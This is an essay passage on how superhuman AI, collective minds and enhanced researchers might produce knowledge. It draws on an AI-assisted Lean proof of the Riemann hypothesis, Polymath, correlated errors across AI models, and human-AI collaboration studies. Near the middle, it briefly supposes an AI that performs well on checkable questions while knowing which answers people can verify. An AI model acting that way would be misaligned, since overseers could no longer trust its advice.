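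The right to refuse enhancement already exists in part. In 2006 Wisconsin banned requiring anyone to have a microchip implanted, and several other US states have passed similar laws. These laws would stop an employer from ordering staff to get a brain implant, but not from hiring only the fastest applicants, even if all of them had implants. Protecting people from that would require something closer to disability law, with duties to adapt jobs and keep services usable without an implant. The greater the real advantage of enhancement, the more those duties would cost.

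Kurzweil mocked a Council of Europe statement that people have a right to inherit genes nobody has artificially changed, calling it a restriction disguised as a right. His objection is reasonable, because that right would prevent parents from choosing to change their children's genes. But it does not apply to a right to remain unenhanced, which would not stop anyone else from getting implants.

He does not propose forcing anyone to enhance. He observes that some people today still want to live as people did in the seventh century, and that they do not hold back early adopters. But he rejects the wish to stay unenhanced and also remain "at the top of the intellectual food chain". He also predicts that enhanced people will win any public debate on the subject, since they "will be far better debaters". Such a debate would be a poor way to settle the question, because a skilled debater can win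 with a bad argument, and unenhanced people, who have the most to lose, would be the least able to spot it.

People who refuse enhancement might need communities and legal exemptions like those of the Amish. Several hundred thousand Amish live in North America with only the technology their churches allow. They have their own farms, businesses and schools, and US law exempts many of them from Social Security taxes and lets their children leave school early. Refusing enhancement would be much harder for people scattered among the majority, as would leaving a global brain.

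## How artilects would produce knowledge

The discoveries of superhuman minds would affect even people who refused enhancement, and Kurzweil expects those discoveries to come extremely fast. He imagines a thousand scientists who, working a thousand times faster than today's, would do a millennium of research in a year.

The arithmetic is correct, and it even leaves out the benefit of artilects' greater intelligence. But it counts an hour of thinking as an hour of research, and most scientists also spend time waiting for something to grow, react or heal.

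Kurzweil adds that machines can share what they have learned almost instantly. A person who has learned French cannot transfer that knowledge to a friend, who also has to study for years. But after Kurzweil's team had spent years training one computer to recognise speech, anyone could download the trained patterns in seconds.

Copying a whole network is as easy as Kurzweil says, but combining what two networks have learned is harder. Erden (2025), in *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity*, explains that training a neural network on a new task tends to erase what it learned before. A machine trained in chemistry therefore could not simply add another machine's knowledge of physics to its own. Developers can mix old examples into the new training, but the storage and computation required grow with the amount the machine has learned. Erden goes too far in calling current methods "completely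 incapable" of adding to existing knowledge, because companies routinely train finished models on new subjects and the models keep most of their abilities. Artilects could also exchange papers and programs, as people do, and read them much faster.

### Research that has to wait

Suppose that a share p of research time is thinking, and that thinking becomes s times faster while everything else takes as long as before. Research as a whole then speeds up by a factor of

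1/((1 − p) + p/s)

The computer designer Gene Amdahl made the same argument about computers in 1967. With p = 0.7 and s = 1,000, the denominator is 0.3 + 0.0007, so the gain is about 3.3. Raising s to a million barely increases the gain, because the waiting still takes 30% of the original time.

| Share of research time spent thinking | Gain if thinking is 1,000 times faster | Gain if it is 1,000,000 times faster |
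|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 70% | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 99% | 91 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 500 | 999 |
| 100% | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

Kurzweil's millennium of progress in a year would require the conditions in the table's last row. Mathematics comes close to that row, because a mathematician needs little besides thought and perhaps a computer. Medicine is nearer the first row. If a new drug takes twelve years, three spent thinking and nine waiting for cells, animals and patients, even infinitely fast thought would only cut the total to nine years.

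The usual reply is that better thinkers need fewer experiments, and so spend less time waiting for results. If artilects cut that waiting time to a tenth in the 70% case, the gain would rise from 3.3 to about 33. To reach 1,000, they would have to cut the waiting time a thousandfold as well.

Savings on that scale do sometimes happen. DeepMind's AlphaFold can predict in minutes the shapes of many proteins that laboratories might have needed months or years to determine. But it learned from roughly 170,000 structures that laboratories had worked out over several decades. Other experiments are hard to skip because researchers run them to discover what nobody predicted. A trial that measures whether patients survive for five years takes at least five years, however intelligent its designer.

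### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Mathematics is therefore the best place to look for an early sign of how artilects would do research, and one appeared there in November 2026. A well-known formula estimates how many prime numbers lie below a given number. For a trillion, the true count is 37,607,912,018 and the formula is off by about 38,000. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, implies that this error never grows much faster than the square root of the number, which for a trillion is a million. The hypothesis itself is that all the zeros of the zeta function lie on a single line, apart from some that mathematicians already understood.

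In August, a member of Anthropic's staff asked an unreleased version of Claude to try to prove the Riemann hypothesis. According to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), Claude failed but raised the proven minimum share of zeros on the critical line from 41.6% to 67.2%. In October, OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results, including a weaker version of the hypothesis. One number theorist said that most of the consequences of the full hypothesis already follow from this weaker version.

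Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a timeline with his proof. It starts with a result from that October release and ends six weeks later. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his announcement at length. In it, Alpöge says his proof descends from a method by the Russian mathematician Sergei Stepanov, who proved an easier relative of the hypothesis in which polynomials replace whole numbers.

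Stepanov's method limits how many points of some kind can exist by constructing a polynomial with a repeated zero at each one. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, counting repeats, so if it has a zero repeated m times at each of N points, N is at most d/m. More repeats therefore give a tighter limit. Mathematicians find repeated zeros by differentiating, but whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of a derivative.

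Alpöge saw how to combine two ideas in a simplified setting and guided Claude to the corresponding situation for whole numbers. This led them to chains of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another, with each lift imitating a repeat. Claude suggested a chain of √X lifts for a sum over the primes up to X, or a million lifts for the primes up to a trillion. After that, Alpöge wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". He admits to knowing little about some of the mathematics involved. Still, Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* observes that this result, unlike other recent ones from AI, seems to have needed its human guide's expertise.

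Few people expected the proof so soon. A week earlier, forecasters on Metaculus had predicted it would come around 2035. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, notes that Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had recently suggested 2050.

### Seventeen million lines

On 20 November Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Williams thinks this is probably more Lean code than people have ever written. No paper accompanied it. Alpöge implied that a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, but Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge later called this a joke and that the real figure was 60,000.

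*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published the next day by the volunteers and experts behind the Lean language and Mathlib, its shared library of mathematics, certified the proof on four grounds. Mathlib already contained a formal statement of the hypothesis, which specialists had vetted. Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly Mathlib's statement, and not an easier one under the same name. Several separately written programs accepted every step. Two of these programs come with formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof. All the programs worked from an inert copy, so malicious code hidden in the files could not have interfered.

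Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, ran his own checks. He reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 files compiled and that the proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms. The files also prove a more general hypothesis about related functions. On 25 November, Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version about 220 times shorter, at about 76,000 lines. It passed Rubinstein's checks the next day.

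### Finding, checking and understanding

In the past, a mathematician who found a proof normally understood it, and colleagues checked it by coming to understand it too. Two other recent cases show how AI can separate finding, checking and understanding a proof in different ways. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic uses Claude to formalize proof of Fermat’s Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude put a human proof from 1995 into a form that computers can check. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) describes how number theorists worked through OpenAI's proof of this weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis and found that it combined familiar ideas in a surprising way.

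| Result | Who found the proof | Who or what checked it | Do people understand it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem | Andrew Wiles | Mathematicians, over months; computers in 2026 | Yes, specialists do |
| Weaker Riemann hypothesis | OpenAI's AI | Mathematicians | Largely |
| Riemann hypothesis | Alpöge and Claude | Computers, within a day | Not yet |

People had a part in all three steps of the Riemann proof. Alpöge chose the problem and the line of attack. People wrote the formal statement and many of the tools used for checking, and they decided which tests would count, but nobody read the 17 million lines. Most of the remaining human work is in understanding the proof. One expert told Quanta Magazine that Alpöge's sketch of the argument "reads like it was written by an insane person".

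That work has started. Rubinstein used three AI systems to write a guide, which had reached 265 pages by 22 November. It reduces the proof to thirteen hypotheses in classical language but does not yet fully prove any of them. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) offers a short derivation that still lacks one of the arithmetic bounds it needs. On 1 December, hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear about the proof, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

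Mathematics therefore comes close to the last row of the speed table only if the goal is a checked result. For people to understand the result, they still have to read and absorb the argument at human speed, even if AI explains it more clearly. A mathematician who spends half her time learning what others have proved could at most double her pace, even if finding and checking proofs took no time. Yates (2026) suggests in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that producing new mathematics may soon stop being a significant bottleneck.

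The split also makes it hard to say who the author of a proof is. OpenAI has been listing the company as the author of its mathematical papers, Anthropic lists Claude, and Google DeepMind still lists people. David Holmes, a mathematician who helped write a declaration on AI in mathematics, told Quanta Magazine that authors traditionally had the idea, took responsibility for it and could answer questions about it. He doesn't think a language model can do all of this. Alpöge has promised to learn and explain the argument, but cannot yet do all of this either.

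### Who will be left to understand

Mathematicians will be needed to understand AI's proofs, but some of the youngest are thinking of leaving the field. In October 2026, three graduate students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published an anonymous survey of 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at nearly 60 institutions. Almost 70% said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics. According to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026), more than three quarters said the speed of AI's progress was reducing their motivation. Over half of those who used AI in their research disliked using it, yet more than 60% paid for it themselves. About 17% of all respondents spent $200 a month on the most expensive version of ChatGPT, often because they feared falling behind in publishing.

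The survey began as one department's questionnaire and then spread, so worried people may have been more likely to answer. Romero (2026), in *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will*, sees the results as a sign of a dying field. But the question he reproduces was about the probability of staying, so someone whose chance fell from 90% to 80% counts the same as someone who has decided to quit. On the other hand, the students collected these answers before the Riemann proof, which probably did not make anyone less worried.

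If many of them do leave, understanding will suffer more than the number of theorems. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), Fields medalist Akshay Venkatesh warns that mathematicians may lose direct experience of mathematical understanding. Computers can store proofs indefinitely, but a field needs a steady supply of trained people who know what the proofs mean and which questions are worth asking next.

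### Proteins and the laboratory

The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky took the Riemann proof as a sign that the same methods could make AI very good "at anything you can definitely test". Much depends on how long the test takes. The proof checker Lean can quickly reject a faulty step, but a biologist has to make a molecule and see what it does.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published four days after the Riemann proof, describes experiments of this kind. The company asked GPT-6.2, a general-purpose model, to design small proteins that would stick to five target proteins, a common first step in developing a drug. The model worked out the proteins' three-dimensional shapes by reasoning and writing code. Specialised biology models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and selected which designs to test.

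Of 322 designs tested in the laboratory, 35 (10.9%) bound to their targets, and every target had at least one success. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026) notes that the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design program, reported 19%, though the two figures come from separate experiments. GPT-6 models did better when they started from proteins that already worked. When they redesigned the binding loops of six small antibodies, 128 of 182 new sequences (70%) bound.

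In these results, a general model did a specialist's work but still depended heavily on the laboratory. About nine in ten designs in the first experiment failed, and neither GPT-6.2 nor the specialised models could predict which ones. At a success rate of 10.9%, a laboratory has to test 26 designs to have a 95% chance of finding at least one that binds, assuming the outcomes are independent. If half of the designs worked, five would be enough. But a laboratory can test 26 designs side by side almost as quickly as five, so a better designer would save more money than time. Most molecules that bind to a target also never become medicines.

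### Knowledge that nobody can follow

The philosopher Paul Humphreys calls a process epistemically opaque to a person who does not know all the steps that matter for justifying its result. It is essentially opaque if human limits prevent that person from ever knowing them all. The Riemann proof is currently opaque to everyone, but perhaps not essentially opaque. Someone reading one line every ten seconds, eight hours a day, would need 16 years to finish the original but 26 days for the short version. That reader might accept every line and still have no idea why the argument works, so removing the opacity would not necessarily bring understanding.

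De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that proofs have traditionally been intelligible and easy to share. Mathematicians often rely on one another's results, but in principle anyone can check a proof without trusting anybody. If only machines can follow a proof, people have to rely on testimony that the check succeeded.

They are right that something is missing, but "empty" is too strong. Mathematicians had proved hundreds of results that begin "if the Riemann hypothesis is true", and all of these now hold without the "if". Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken also set a precedent in 1976, when they proved that four colours are enough for any map by using a computer to check far more cases than a person could. Many mathematicians disliked the proof but came to accept the theorem.

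It seems reasonable to trust a result that nobody can explain if people understand what it claims and outsiders can repeat the check without relying on whoever found it. The Riemann proof meets these conditions. Medicine has long relied on similar ones. Surgeons used general anaesthetics for well over a century without a full explanation of how they work, because anyone could see that patients slept through operations and woke up afterwards.

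Artilects might produce results that fail these conditions. Mathematicians could vet the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis because it is short and uses ideas they already had. An artilect's theorem might need a million lines of new definitions before anyone could even state it, and a computer could then certify the theorem without anyone understanding what it meant. If an artilect recommended a policy to prevent a war in thirty years, people could not check the advice quickly and would have to rely on the artilect's record and honesty. A good record on questions whose answers can be checked quickly would be limited evidence that its long-term advice was sound, particularly if the artilect knew which answers people could check.

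### Who may see a discovery

All of this assumes that outsiders can see the result. In early December 2026, *The New York Times* reported that the US National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that protects messages, payments and passwords. The agency also wanted a small team to coordinate with it on any further work. The companies had found weaknesses and told the government about them.

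OpenAI and Anthropic responded in a joint statement on 5 December. They said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, that they had restricted access to the findings, and that they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. They did not announce a pause. Shafi Goldwasser, a leading cryptographer, argued for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories.

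An earlier case supports her. In July, Anthropic published an attack on HAWK, a proposed standard for digital signatures that had survived two years of expert review. The attack effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys, which for a 128-bit key would cut an attacker's work from about 3 × 10^38 steps to 2 × 10^19. HAWK's designers withdrew the proposal the next day, before anyone had used it. Claude and one researcher had needed only 60 hours and about $100,000 to find the attack, so a rival could probably have found it too.

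Publishing is riskier when a weak system is already in use, because replacing it can take years and attackers could start at once. It then makes sense to keep the discovery secret for a while, if somebody uses the time to replace the system. But the easier such discoveries become, the less time secrecy provides.

If artilects made most discoveries, the companies or governments that ran them would face this choice much more often, and would have commercial and military reasons to keep results secret. Outsiders could still test some claims about secret results. For example, a company could show that it can break a cipher by decoding messages chosen by outsiders, without revealing its method. Outsiders would then know that the cipher was unsafe, but they would have to rediscover the weakness themselves to learn why.

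## How collective minds and enhanced researchers would produce knowledge

Members of a collective mind and cyborgs would help to make discoveries, whereas an artilect's discoveries would reach people as finished results. Nobody has built a collective mind or cyborgs of this kind, but researchers have measured how well weaker versions of both work. Mathematicians have tried doing research in large open groups, and many scientists now work with AI.

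### Who did what in Polymath

In January 2009 Timothy Gowers, a Cambridge mathematician and Fields medallist, asked on his blog whether readers could solve a hard research problem by posting comments. He called the experiment the Polymath Project. Science News' *Mathematics by collaboration* quotes his hope for "a sort of super-mathematician" whose brain would be made up of bits of the brains of many linked people, so that no individual would have to think very hard.

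Its first problem was the density Hales–Jewett theorem. Scientific American's *Problem Solved, LOL* compares it to playing noughts and crosses alone and trying to lose. If the board has enough dimensions, you soon cannot avoid making a line. Mathematicians had proved the theorem in 1991 with advanced tools from other fields, but Gowers wanted an elementary proof. The Mathematical Association of America (MAA, 2009) reported that the first replies came from the mathematician Jozsef Solymosi, an Arizona schoolteacher named Jason Dyer, and Terence Tao. Gowers announced a solution within six weeks.

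The size of the super-mathematician depends on who is counted. *A collaborative path to scientific discovery* (Gargiulo, Castaldo and colleagues, 2021) reports posts from 118 people. Michael Nielsen, who hosted the project's wiki, counted 23 people who had made notable mathematical contributions in the first seven weeks. Six professionals did most of the work.

The eighth project shows better what the other contributors can add. In 2013 Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of neighbouring prime numbers are at most 70 million apart. Polymath set out to lower that figure. Polymath (2014), in *The "bounded gaps between primes" Polymath project*, collects the participants' own accounts, which make it possible to say who supplied what:

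| Contributor | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Five groups of participants | Improved separate steps of Zhang's proof |
| Terence Tao | Explained the proof in blog posts and coordinated the groups |
| János Pintz | Almost eliminated an error term that had begun to block progress |
| Étienne Fouvry and three colleagues | Replaced one of Zhang's key estimates with a simpler and stronger one |
| Thomas Engelsma | Opened a database of calculations he had made over a decade earlier |
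| James Maynard | Found a new method while working alone |

Tao compares the five groups to a production line. When one group improved an estimate, the next used it to get a better value for its own step, and the last group produced a new bound on the gap between primes. For several weeks the bound fell almost daily. After three months it was 4,680, about 15,000 times smaller than Zhang's.

Several of the missing pieces came from people who were not involved at the start. Philippe Michel, one of Fouvry's colleagues, thought that without an open project they would probably never have published their improvement and would have forgotten it. Readers also noticed when the group had rediscovered something already in the literature. *Mathematical practice, crowdsourcing, and social machines* (2013) distinguishes Polymath from the website MathOverflow, where people post questions they think someone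 else can already answer. A collective mind would need both to solve new problems and to find answers that someone already has, and Polymath did some of each.

The biggest advance came from outside the project. Maynard had deliberately avoided working too close to it, and he returned to one of his old ideas, which cut the bound to 600 and made the hardest part of Zhang's proof unnecessary. Tao was independently reaching similar conclusions. Maynard then joined the group, and together they lowered the bound to 246. If a network had drawn every expert into improving Zhang's method, it might have taken longer to find a better one.

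Polymath was also less egalitarian than Gowers had hoped. Gargiulo and colleagues found that the most active tenth of contributors wrote about 80% of the posts in four of the five projects they studied. Kloumann, Tan and colleagues, in *Internet Collaboration on Extremely Difficult Problems*, found that research discussions were more dominated by a few people than similar discussions of olympiad problems, which participants knew to be solvable. But a network could not ignore its occasional members, because a single post from one of them sometimes sent the work in a new direction. Important posts are also hard to spot. When Kloumann and colleagues asked graduate students in applied mathematics to pick out the comments that participants had marked as highlights, the students did only about as well as a computer program, and the task was difficult for both.

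### Checking work among strangers

Emmanuel Kowalski, another of Fouvry's colleagues, checked the eighth project's first paper line by line and recalculated every numerical constant. He found one minor mathematical mistake, and the journal's referees found a few more. Kowalski warned that a paper this long could have serious errors if its authors wrote their sections separately and nobody like Tao guided them.

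Checking by hand becomes impractical when a project makes millions of claims. *The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) describes how more than fifty people handled a project of this size. They took 4,694 simple algebraic laws, such as x ◇ y = y ◇ x, which says that the order of combining two things does not matter, and asked whether each law implies each of the others. They answered all 22,028,942 questions in about seven months.

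If law A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C, so only 10,657 of some 8.2 million true implications needed a direct proof. Automatic theorem provers handled many of the remaining questions, though the hardest one took people several months. Contributors had to submit their proofs in Lean, which checks each step, so they could build on strangers' proofs without having to trust the strangers.

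Even with Lean, a project needs people who understand it as a whole. Lean cannot check whether a formal statement means what its author intended, so the organisers reviewed the definitions themselves. They also set tasks and helped contributors who were stuck. Most sciences have no equivalent of Lean, so a collective mind would usually have to rely on members who check one another's work and make different mistakes.

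### Why the mistakes have to differ

Suppose a jar holds 100 sweets and five people guess 92, 97, 101, 104 and 106. The high and low errors cancel, so the average is exactly 100. Now suppose all five have read the same misleading label, which raises each guess by 12. The average rises to 112, and asking another thousand people who have read the label will not bring it down.

An AI that many people consult can act like that label, even if it helps each of them. Imagine 1,000 people who estimate some quantity with a typical error of 10, and an AI whose typical error is 6. Each person takes the midpoint between their own estimate and the AI's. Individual errors fall from 10 to somewhere between 5.8 and 6.9, but the error of the group's average may rise or fall:

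| People's own errors | Group's error without AI | Group's error with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Independent of one another | 0.3 | 3.0 |
| Correlation of 0.2, unrelated to the AI's error | 4.5 | 3.7 |
| Correlation of 0.2, with the AI sharing their common error | 4.5 | 5.2 |

In the first row, everyone improves but the group gets ten times worse. But real people also share errors, because they read the same newspapers and went to similar schools. The second row shows that when people share errors, an AI that makes different ones would help the group as well as its members. So the effect on the group depends heavily on whether AI models share errors with one another and with us.

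In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 among people. By the formula for teams of AI agents, three models with that correlation are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones, so asking a second company's model adds little. Before ChatGPT appeared, human forecasters also tended to make errors on the same topics as the models, which would fit the table's last row, but that comparison covered only five topics.

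The figure of 0.77 probably exaggerates the problem. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, even though they shared only a lack of knowledge. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues more generally that models can look too alike simply because some questions are hard for all of them.

One way to reduce this difficulty is to look only at questions that both models get wrong. Kim, Garg and colleagues did this for more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of multiple-choice questions, pairs of models chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas picking among the wrong answers at random would have given a third. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so people would probably also agree more than a third of the time. The more accurate models agreed more in their errors, even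 when different companies had made them, which is more worrying for a global brain.

Training seems to be part of the reason copies of a model make similar errors. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) compared small models before and after training that rewards the kinds of answer people prefer. In one model, this training raised the correlation between copies' errors from 0.56 to 0.80. They also found that ten copies of one model were equivalent to only 1.4 independent forecasters, while mixing models from different families raised this to about 2.2.

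Shared AI errors have not yet shown up in expert forecasts. Spiro looked at 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT launched and found no clear sign that it had pulled forecasters' predictions towards its own. But the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size he measured, and Metaculus forecasters had little reason to copy the models, which were less accurate than they were. A network with less expert members could guard against shared errors by having members record their own judgements before consulting an AI.

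### Scientists who use AI

Kurzweil's enhanced researcher would have the AI inside her head. No implant helps anyone do research, so the closest evidence comes from people who use AI on a screen. They can communicate with it only as fast as they type and read, and an implant might be faster. An important difference is that they know which ideas came from the machine, while Kurzweil expects enhanced people to be unable to tell.

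*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, published in *Nature* in 2026, is the largest study of AI in science. It covers 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. Hao, Xu and colleagues trained a language model to identify research that used AI, and experts confirmed that it did so fairly reliably. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not, received nearly five times as many citations, and became leaders of research projects 1.37 years sooner.

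The researchers then measured how broad a range of topics the papers covered. They converted each paper's title and abstract into a point in a mathematical space where similar papers lie close together, then measured the distance from the centre of a batch of papers to its farthest point. This distance was 4.63% smaller for AI papers than for others. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to engage with one another, which suggests that many people work near a popular result without building on each other's work.

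Much of the narrowing seems to come from differences in how much data is available. AI needs many examples to learn from, so it draws scientists to fields that already have them and away from questions with little evidence, such as how natural phenomena began. James Evans, a co-author of the study, expects societies of people and AI agents to emerge. To avoid the same narrowing, these societies would need to reward members for working where there is little data.

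The study compares AI papers with other papers, so it does not show that science as a whole has shrunk. AI papers made up only 0.75% of the total. Most of these used AI methods older than chatbots, and the study left out mathematics and computer science. More productive scientists may also have been quicker to adopt AI. AI users' advantage remained when the researchers compared people with similar early careers, but they accept that they cannot fully establish the cause.

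### When the human half makes things worse

Experiments can compare performance more directly than counts of published papers can. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. MIT Sloan reports that the combination worked best for creating content and for tasks at which people were better than the AI, while decisions tended to be worse.

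More recent AI has not changed this pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated successor to that review, draws on 1,955 results:

| Comparison, in standard deviations | 2024 review | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI, against people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI, against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The second comparison in the update uses only 171 results, because most experiments did not test the AI alone. Results also varied widely, so the average is a poor guide to any particular task.

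A researcher can improve on an AI's answers only if she overrules it mainly when it is wrong. Suppose the AI is right 90% of the time and she is right 70% of the time. If she overrules it at random in a fifth of cases, the pair is right 86% of the time, which is worse than the AI alone. If their errors were independent and she always knew whom to believe, the pair would be right 97% of the time. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that people and AI may rely on the same literature and data, in which case even perfect judgement about whom to believe would gain less.

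People can learn this judgement if they find out how their decisions turned out. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalysed 74 studies from the earlier review. When the AI explained its answers and people also received feedback, the pair tended to outperform either one alone. With explanations but no feedback, the pair tended to do worse than the better of the two alone, perhaps because a fluent explanation makes a wrong answer more convincing.

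This is a problem for Kurzweil's version of the merger, because a researcher who cannot tell the machine's ideas from her own cannot learn how much to trust the machine. An implant might help by marking its suggestions in a way she could feel, but that would preserve the boundary between person and machine that Kurzweil expects to disappear.

### Ciphers that waited for centuries

Historical ciphers suit enhanced researchers well because they get feedback almost immediately. In October 2026 the news agency AFP reported that people using general-purpose AI models had solved dozens of these ciphers that autumn. Carter Church, an engineer, took six hours to decipher an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, said that AI had helped people crack most of the list since mid-September.

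A solution to a long cipher can largely be checked without outside evidence, because a wrong key almost always produces nonsense. For a cipher that swaps each letter of the alphabet for another, Shannon's theory implies that about 25 letters of English are usually enough to leave only one sensible reading. Very short messages can have several. Historians still have to decide whether a decoded message is genuine and what it refers to.

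The ciphers show that AI doesn't only draw people towards popular topics with plenty of data. Few scholars had time to spend months on an obscure letter that might yield nothing, but an attempt that takes an evening is worth making. Still, the solvers worked from a list of letters that someone had already found in archives and recognised as worth reading.

### Whether the user's own skill survives

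A person who solves a cipher with AI may learn how ciphers work or may only learn how to ask. Three randomised trials of AI tutors, all from 2026, give some idea of what makes the difference, though they tested students and not researchers:

| Trial | Result |
|---|---|
| Sierra Leone, eight weeks with Google's Gemini tutor, led by teachers | Maths scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations |
| 18 middle schools in Tennessee, Khan Academy with an AI tutor | Small gains, much like those without the tutor |
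| A US university, 30 instructors | Final grades fell by 0.37 standard deviations |

Google DeepMind, which reported the first trial in June, equates the gain with more than a year of typical progress. The gain would move an average student up to about the 60th percentile. The university result, which Liu and colleagues published in October, would move the same student down to about the 36th.

In the Tennessee trial, Oreopoulos and Low found that students seldom used the tutor, so the trial provides little evidence about the effect of using one. The other two studies differ in country, age, subject and measure of success, so no single explanation for their different results is certain. One plausible explanation is that the teachers in Sierra Leone made sure students did the thinking, while some university students let the tutor do it for them. In Sierra Leone, stronger students gained most,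 so help from AI may also widen differences in skill.

Junior scientists may have fewer chances to learn research in future. Hao and colleagues found that teams using AI had 31% fewer of them, averaging about two instead of three. The juniors who remained did well, but a field that trains fewer beginners will later have fewer experts.

A researcher with a permanent implant would still need unaided skill if the implant's AI were usually right but sometimes badly wrong, because the researcher would have to catch its errors. Few people now need to do long division because calculators hardly ever get it wrong. In the experiments, people added most where they were better than the AI to begin with. If using the implant weakens unaided skill, the biological part of an enhanced mind will gradually have less to contribute.

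### Choosing, checking and understanding

A collective mind tends to choose questions that many people can work on at once. Andrew Sutherland, who took part in the prime-gaps project, attributed its success partly to the problem's fame, its division into nearly independent parts, and a number that let everyone track their progress. Several other Polymath projects stalled when the first ideas failed and people lost interest. An enhanced researcher could stay with an unfashionable question for years, as Zhang did without AI. But if she needs grants and promotion, the rewards that Hao and colleagues measured will push her towards questions her machine handles well.

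The network is clearly better at checking work than a single enhanced researcher, provided its members do not all consult the same models. A researcher who reviews her own work uses the same extension that helped produce it, so she will probably miss the errors she missed the first time. She would need colleagues with different extensions, so good research by cyborgs would require at least a loose network.

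An enhanced individual might understand a discovery better than a collective mind would. The first paper from the prime-gaps project was 163 pages long, and Tao observed that nobody had needed to absorb all of it during the research. Wouter Castryck, a participant, admitted that he had not grasped every detail and was uncomfortable with this as a co-author. In a much larger network, the members might together understand every step of a discovery without any one of them understanding the whole.

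A sufficiently enhanced person could perhaps hold all 163 pages, or the 76,000 lines of the shorter Riemann proof, in mind at once. Today's tools don't give their users that ability, as Alpöge found when Claude overtook him. An implant might give it to the person or only to the machine part of her mind. Researchers could test this by asking her to explain the proof with the link switched off.
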